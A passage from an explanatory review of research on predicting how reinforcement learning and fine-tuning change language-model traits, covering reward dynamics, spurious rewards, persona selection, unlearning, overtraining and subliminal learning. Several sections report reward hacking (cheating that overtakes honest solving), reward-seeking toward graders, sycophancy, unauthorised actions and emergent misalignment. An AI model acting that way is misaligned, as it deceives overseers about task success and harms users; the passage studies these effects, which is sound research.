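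To measure copying, Soubki and colleagues asked 512 questions with two different wrong hints each. They took the rate at which the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same option when the hint suggested another wrong one. This score is 1 for a model that always copies and 0 for one that ignores hints. They also sampled responses from every checkpoint, calculated each response's probability under the next checkpoint, and added up the estimated covariances over 100 training steps. On average across seeds, the totals were within 0.033 of the measured changes.

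This close agreement shows that about a thousand responses per prompt version are enough to estimate the covariance accurately. It is weaker evidence that the rule is right, because the Price equation is an identity and holds for any training method. Each weight also requires the probability of a response under the next checkpoint, so the calculation can only explain a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a forecast would need a further assumption about how the weights develop.

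Their other language-model experiment comes closer to a forecast. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to split the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base into many separate directions, called features. They then correlated each feature with correctness in up to 1,200 base-model responses to school word problems. After choosing 15 features, they ran 20 steps of GRPO, training only the layers above the one they were measuring so that each response's feature scores stayed fixed. Features correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, those correlated with wrong answers became weaker, and neutral ones mostly stayed near their starting levels.

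Base samples predicted the direction of change, but not its size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept rising afterwards. The forecast of size may have been poor because the correlations pooled responses to all questions, so they partly measured which features appear in answers to easy questions.

Developers also want to know why a trait is spreading, so that they can change the right part of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and report that it held up across several RL pipelines and models. Earlier debate about these pressures was mostly qualitative.

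### When two behaviours earn the same reward

The reweighting formula keeps the relative frequencies of correct responses constant, so two equally rewarded behaviours should grow by the same factor. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation, uses a very small model to show why actual RL updates may not work this way.

The model has three possible actions. Each has an adjustable number θ, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

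πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₃))

Policy gradient methods such as GRPO change θᵢ on average in proportion to

πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the action's reward and r̄ the current average reward. The factor πᵢ is there because training can reinforce an action only when it samples it. If actions A and B earn the same reward r, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes in proportion to

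(π_A − π_B) × (r − r̄)

This is positive as long as A is the more common action and a worse third action keeps the average below r. Being ahead therefore makes A's lead grow, which Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

Suppose A and B both earn 1, C earns 0, and A starts out twice as common as B. Following the equations with very small steps gives:

| Stage of training | A | B | C | A for every B |
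|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 5% | 85% | 2.0 |
| 50% success | 38% | 12% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 90% success | 79% | 11% | 10% | 7.2 |
| 99% success | 95% | 4% | 1% | 22 |

B more than doubles before it declines, so someone who saw only the early checkpoints would expect it to keep growing. With exact reweighting, A would still be only twice as common as B at the end.

Real training samples a limited number of actions at each step, so chance affects the result. When Geodesic started A and B at equal probabilities, training could end up favouring either, depending on which one the first few batches happened to contain. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation. The same base model and training plan can therefore produce different habits, so the best forecast may be only a probability for each.

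If the rewards differ, a common behaviour can stay more common for a while even though a rarer one earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can get full marks on all of them by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly. The average reward is then about 0.8, so cheating still earns 0.2 more, and with enough training it takes over. A developer who stops the run during the honest phase might think the training succeeded.

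The post presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof about language models. They have one task and three actions, each with its own parameter. But a language model uses the same weights for every response, so training on one behaviour can also strengthen a competing behaviour. A KL penalty would also limit the growth of the winning behaviour, because it penalises departures from the base model's original mix.

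### The format that wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested which behaviour training amplifies in language models whose pretraining data they controlled. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 had solutions written as code in recognisably different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 had solutions in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which set a response imitated. They then trained the models on GSM8K with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers.

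With every mixture, the model soon wrote almost all its solutions in one format, often within the first pass through the training questions. This was also when accuracy rose most. The winner was usually the format in which the base model had been most accurate, but not always:

- One 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. TinyGSM won.
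- Another had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data and started with a similar split. This time OpenMathInstruct1 won, although TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. The final model was less accurate than the first one.
- A 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, its rarest format at the start. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture had settled on TinyGSM.

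Geodesic's equation helps explain which formats training amplifies, because the push on a format depends on both its share of responses and its accuracy. Suppose a common format makes up 62% of responses, a rare one makes up 28%, and the other 10% always fail. If the common format is right 20% of the time and the rare one 40%, the average is 23.6%, so the common format is below average and shrinks. If they are right 30% and 32% of the time, both are above average, and the common format gets the larger push. A forecaster therefore needs each format's accuracy as well as its frequency, and chance can have a large effect on the outcome when the accuracies are close.

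In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some of the solutions in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, while pass@1 ended up about as high as with the weaker penalty. Training also reduced variety within a format, even variety that could hardly have affected the reward. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used two kinds of quotation marks around its descriptions of the problem before RL, and consistently used one afterward.

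*Select and Improve* found that RL could lead a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, instead of settling on one strategy for all of them. This would be hard to predict from overall rates, but a forecaster could compare the strategies' success rates on each type of problem.

Much of what RL amplifies early on may be formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared a model's internal features before and after a short RL run. The run strengthened features representing arithmetic signs, mathematical markup and breaks between steps, and weakened features representing things such as units and the people or objects in the problem. When the strengthened features were added to the base model's activity, with no change to its weights, its accuracy matched the trained model's within the margin of error. This held whether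 or not the test required the answer in the trained format.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave rewards at random. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 24.1 when they rewarded wrong answers and 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

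Random rewards have no covariance with any trait, so they cannot have selected for better reasoning. But the Price equation uses the weights ω, which depend on the training algorithm as well as the rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards mainly to the limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit leaves likely tokens much more room to rise than unlikely ones, so on average it pushes the model towards what it already tends to do. Without the limit, random rewards brought no reliable gain.

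Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing code in 65% of its responses, though it could not run the code, and these responses were correct more often than the others. Training raised the share to over 90%, even with the uninformative rewards. The same amplification would not improve a model whose most common behaviours are no more accurate than its rarer ones.

A trait's correlation with reward is not always enough to forecast whether training will amplify it. In the random-reward runs, this correlation was irrelevant, but the samples still helped predict the result because the habit that was already dominant in them grew. A forecaster should record which habits are dominant as well as which ones correlate with success, and should know how the training algorithm limits updates.

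### Selecting a character

Training may also amplify related traits together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If the rewarded responses are more typical of a careless character than a careful one, training could make the model more careless in general, including on subjects it wasn't trained on in post-training.

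Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code led GPT-4o to recommend enslaving humans, is the best-known evidence for this view. None of the training examples contained such remarks, so the covariance between the remarks and insecure code would have been zero in those examples. The Price equation still holds on the test questions, but its weights there depend on how an update generalises from one kind of prompt to another, which the rewards on the training prompts don't determine.

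*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this idea to motivations, meaning the internal features that a model uses to imitate a character, not anything the model feels. Reward can only act on motivations that shape some of the sampled responses. A model might therefore end up with a poor motivation because a better one never shaped any of its samples.

Ordinary samples may not distinguish these motivations. In another of Geodesic's toy models, two patterns of thought lead to the same successful behaviour in training, but one leads to failure in new situations. As before, the pattern that is more common at the start becomes dominant. Runs with different starting mixes look identical throughout training and behave differently only afterwards. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), whom Geodesic cites, produced similar results with language models they had deliberately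 fine-tuned to contain such a mixture, which shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

If post-training selects among characters, changing the characters in the pretraining data should change the post-trained model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The base models' answers were therefore informative about the final models, but a forecaster relying on them would have overestimated how much the final models differed from one another.

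Traits also seem fairly stable when training doesn't select for or against them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) fine-tuned models to have one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, hopelessness or a mystical tone, and then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. The repeated training mostly had little further effect on the traits. The covariance rule can explain this. Training on an unfiltered sample of a model's own responses does not systematically favour any of them, so the selection term should be close to zero, apart from chance. The study counted only changes of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so it could have missed slow drift.

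### Tendencies that appear late

Long RL is a much harder test for traits set in pretraining. Geodesic Research, which did the work on alignment pretraining, now thinks RL on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. It says the benefits have already degraded in replications of its work, and it lists sycophancy, unauthorised actions and efforts to appear successful among the habits RL can favour. It also believes nobody has seriously tested how well a good starting point resists this pressure. It is now testing this by training large open models, mostly one with 120 billion parameters, with RL on agent tasks.

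A particular concern is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to analyse when training would favour this over habits that earn high rewards without any thought of the reward. In the model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The diversity needed roughly follows a power law in the starting probability of reward-seeking. The likely reason is that a habit suited to one task helps only on that task, while thinking about the grader can help on all of them. If so, the frequency of reward-seeking in samples from a few tasks would be a poor guide to the result of training on thousands.

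The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that takes checkpoints from different stages of RLVR and fine-tunes each on invented documents about what its grader favours and what some other authority, such as the user or the law, favours. The test measures which of the two the model follows, and how this changes during RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find a shift toward the grader. This single failed replication shows that RLVR doesn't produce a detectable shift in every model, but it can't rule out reward-seeking in models that have had more RL or different tasks.

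Even a clear increase in a tendency would not prove that RL created it, because the base model might already have had it at a rate too low to show up in samples. A tendency can also appear late in training without earning more reward. For example, the multilingual gibberish in the one-problem run described earlier did not make the answer more correct. A forecaster who repeats the trait measurements during training is less likely to miss such changes, but the forecast is then no longer based on the base model alone.

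## Models with similar samples that respond differently to training

Two models with the same output distribution may respond differently to training, because training acts on a model's weights, and many different weight settings give the same outputs. Forecasting from samples alone means assuming that the two models will respond in the same way.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a × b. It behaves the same whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small step of gradient descent changes the product a × b in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore moves the second model about 50 times as far. With Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, it would move about five times as far.

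Larger networks can also compute the same function with different weights. *Neural Teleportation* (2020) rescales a network's weights and activation functions without changing the function it computes, and finds that the original and rescaled networks train differently. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022), Zhao, Walters and colleagues use this to speed up training by moving to weights with the same loss but a more useful gradient. Knowing every output of two such networks would not be enough to predict how fast each one learns. But researchers constructed these pairs on purpose, so the pairs do not show that real language models with similar samples respond to training differently enough to matter.

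### Two models that both seem to know no Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest test with language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model with the same architecture on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same probabilities.

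All three models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each on Korean text for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, at ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two at every learning rate, while the fresh copy learned about as slowly as the English-only model. They found a similar result for models with 300 million parameters that had learned either all four arithmetic operations or only addition and subtraction.

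In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained an arithmetic model for ten steps towards maximally uncertain answers. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction. They then trained a randomly initialised model to copy the resulting model. The copy was also bad at multiplication and division, but it relearned them substantially more slowly than the model it had copied.

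They also produced intermediate cases. They shrank the suppressed model's weights, added noise, and trained the damaged model to reproduce its outputs from before the damage, instead of starting the copy from random weights. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned the ability. Remnants of the ability in the weights therefore probably caused the fast relearning.

The experiment is strong evidence that models with similar outputs can respond differently to training, because the formerly bilingual model and the fresh copy had the same architecture and teacher and differed mainly in their starting weights. It is weaker evidence about ordinary base models, whose developers have not trained them to stop showing an ability. A forecaster should worry most about a "base model" whose developer has tried to remove something from it.

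### Whether better samples would have helped

More samples on the same kind of text would probably not have distinguished the Korean models, because Lee and colleagues matched the full probability distribution over next tokens, which contains more information than any finite set of samples.

Exact tail probabilities might have worked better, because KL divergence is barely affected by differences in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Suppose the English-only model gives the correct Korean token a probability of one in a million, and the formerly bilingual model gives it one in 100,000. This tenfold difference adds less than 0.00001 nats to the divergence. A forecaster with access to the probabilities could look for such a difference by checking whether a model consistently gives correct continuations higher probabilities than similar incorrect ones. This takes one pass through the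 model for each text and no sampling.

Other prompts might also have revealed the ability. The models matched on ordinary English and Korean text, but they might have differed on a prompt containing a Korean lesson, just as a password-locked model looks weak until the prompt contains the password. However, nobody can test every prompt, and a forecaster who found a faint trace of Korean could not tell from that alone how fast the model would relearn the language.

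### When a better base model gets worse after fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when no one has tried to hide an ability. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

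They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, the models pretrained on more text lost more of their ability to predict that text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. More pretraining therefore improves a model but also increases the damage from later changes to its weights, and eventually the extra damage can exceed the improvement.

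The learning rate may matter more than the length of pretraining. Developers usually lower it during pretraining, which, according to Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, lets a model settle where small changes to its weights have larger effects. The developers of SmolLM3-3B kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, and this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply, as did forgetting after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also cannot be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens.

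Overtraining raises a different objection to forecasting from samples than the Korean experiment does. The two OLMo checkpoints have different output distributions, so a forecaster could tell them apart, but the base-model scores rank them in the wrong order. The effect was also small, and it did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

How much a model forgets also depends on how the developer fine-tunes it. Rofin and colleagues found that among models with the same SFT training loss, those trained with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced forgetting by switching gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning, or by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes pretraining to produce less sensitive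 checkpoints.

Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of pretraining, can also separate the best base model from the best starting point. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of it and fine-tuned them on six kinds of reasoning task. The last two columns show which amount worked best:

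| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For every model except the 4-billion-parameter one, the version with the lowest loss was not the best one to fine-tune. This is good evidence against choosing a base model by its loss, but weaker evidence against judging one by its samples, because models with similar losses can still differ in pass@k.

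### A trait passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher, a copy of the model prompted to have a trait such as a preference for a certain colour, writes sequences of numbers. The student, a second copy, often becomes more likely to show the same trait or a related one after training on those numbers.

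Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect, found that it depended on teacher and student sharing a starting point. A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

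η × Jᵀ(JΔ)

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about, and can transfer the trait. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is different, so its weights need not move in a similar direction.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) tests this with small networks. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match three of the teacher's non-digit outputs on images of noise. The paper attributes the transfer of digit recognition to the coordinate system that the shared starting weights give both networks, not to information about digits in the three outputs.

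Evidence from language models is mixed. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports that a student with the same ancestor as its teacher recovered a substantial fraction of the teacher's gain of 7.9 percentage points on one programming benchmark, but almost none of its 2.4-point gain on another. Students with incompatible ancestors gained nothing from two teachers with larger advantages, of 17.7 and 40.3 points.

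But *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a kind of transfer that doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights. A trait passed from a model based on Pythia to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which has the same tokenizer but different pretraining data and architecture. In all eight comparisons, a student with the teacher's starting weights picked up no more of the trait than one from a different base model. The paper suggests that models trained on similar text represent tokens in similar ways, which would let the trait pass between them.

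Subliminal learning is a serious objection to forecasting from samples when a developer trains a model on text from a close relative, which is common in distillation. Two students with similar samples could respond differently to the same numbers, and a forecaster could not explain why from the samples or from reading the numbers. Asking which model wrote the data can reduce the risk. It might also help to compare the probability the student assigns to the numbers with and without a prompt that gives it the trait, as with the insecure-code data. Subliminal learning gives little reason to distrust a forecast when the text comes from an unrelated source, such as human-written solutions.

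### Testing random changes to the weights

A forecaster who has the weights can measure some of what samples do not show. The least demanding test is the noise test for overtraining, which requires no training and no long responses. It can indicate that fine-tuning will damage existing abilities, but it does not measure how well the model will learn a new task. In one of Springer and colleagues' experiments, longer pretraining kept improving results on the image task used for fine-tuning, even while other abilities suffered.

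Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ask instead how often random changes help. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

where θ is the model's weights, ε is random noise, and m is the required improvement on a task. In Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models had a higher density. Changes that helped with one task often hurt others.

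To put this to use, they tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of problems, and chose each answer by a vote among those versions. This mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same training compute, although the usual scores for reinforcement learning came from a single answer without a vote. On GSM8K, the method took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from corrected formatting and 12.3 from problems the original model had got wrong.

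Much of the density may reflect variety that samples already show, which would make it a weaker measure of trainability than it seems. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. With the same selection and voting, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH500, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. Ordinary sampling followed by a majority vote reached 77.7%. Success with random weight changes is therefore not good evidence of useful structure near the pretrained weights, though Dufour and colleagues do not rule out such structure, especially in models larger than the 7 billion parameters they tested.

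Measuring the density also takes a lot of compute, since testing 1,000 changes on 200 problems each requires 200,000 responses. Even then, chance can inflate the result. Suppose a change has no real effect on accuracy but alters whether the model is right on 40 of the 200 problems, with each equally likely to switch either way. The change will still appear to raise accuracy by five points or more about 8% of the time. And since larger models are better at most things, finding that the density rises with model size does not show that it can predict which of two similar models will train better.

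### A short trial fine-tune

The most direct way to find out how a model responds to training is to train it a little. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used trial runs to predict when future models would start to do better than chance on a task. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, on different amounts of data and fitted

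score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once the loss falls below a threshold, E(D), where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The threshold rises with D, so weaker models begin to succeed. Extending the fitted curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt predicts when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

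Suppose a model scores above chance on a task only if its loss is below 1.8 nats when prompted, or below 2.0 after fine-tuning. Checkpoints with losses of 1.9 and 2.1 would both score at chance when prompted, but only the first would improve with fine-tuning. A trial fine-tuning run can therefore distinguish models whose prompted scores look the same.

On four benchmarks, Snell and colleagues predicted the threshold for prompted models to within 0.1 nats, sometimes using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. Their method needs many fine-tuning runs, though often on only a few hundred examples each, and they designed it to forecast larger models, not the result of full post-training. A forecaster with one base model and one training plan would learn more from a few short runs of the planned training, though these can mislead if a behaviour grows early in training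 and later declines.

### Borrowing from earlier training runs

A developer who has already trained a base model on several rewards can use the results to predict the effect of a new one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from the exponential formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights α₁ to αₙ, and all the runs use the same β, the formula gives

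π_new(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^α₁ × … × (πₙ(y)/π₀(y))^αₙ

where π₁ to πₙ are the models trained on the old rewards. Suppose the new reward is half of one old reward plus half of another. If the first old model makes a response four times as likely as the base model does, and the second leaves it unchanged, the response's predicted probability doubles before normalisation.

The method finds the weights for a new reward by scoring a small set of responses and fitting those scores to the old models' log-probability changes. It then combines the models' predictions one token at a time. This only approximates the formula, but it lets the forecaster sample from the predicted model. In tests on math problems with rewards for both correctness and length, the predicted models came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length.

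The new reward need not be an exact combination of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 versions of Qwen3-0.6B on different rewards and found that the weight changes had almost nothing in common, while the changes in output probabilities followed far fewer patterns. This partly counters the objection that samples miss what matters in the weights, because quite different weight changes can have similar effects on behaviour when the base model and training prompts are the same.

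A poor fit on held-out responses gives some warning of a bad forecast. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the trained model's gain in reward and was no closer to that model than the base model was. Three of the 23 predictions with a good fit failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

The old models require the most compute, because each needs its own reinforcement learning run and all of them must run together to generate the predicted responses. Once they are trained, a new reward requires scores for only a small set of responses, which could save a lot of compute or human labor if the scores come from a large model or from people. Hamidieh and colleagues used mostly very small language models and did not test whether the method predicts unintended effects, such as rare failures that are missing from the scored responses.
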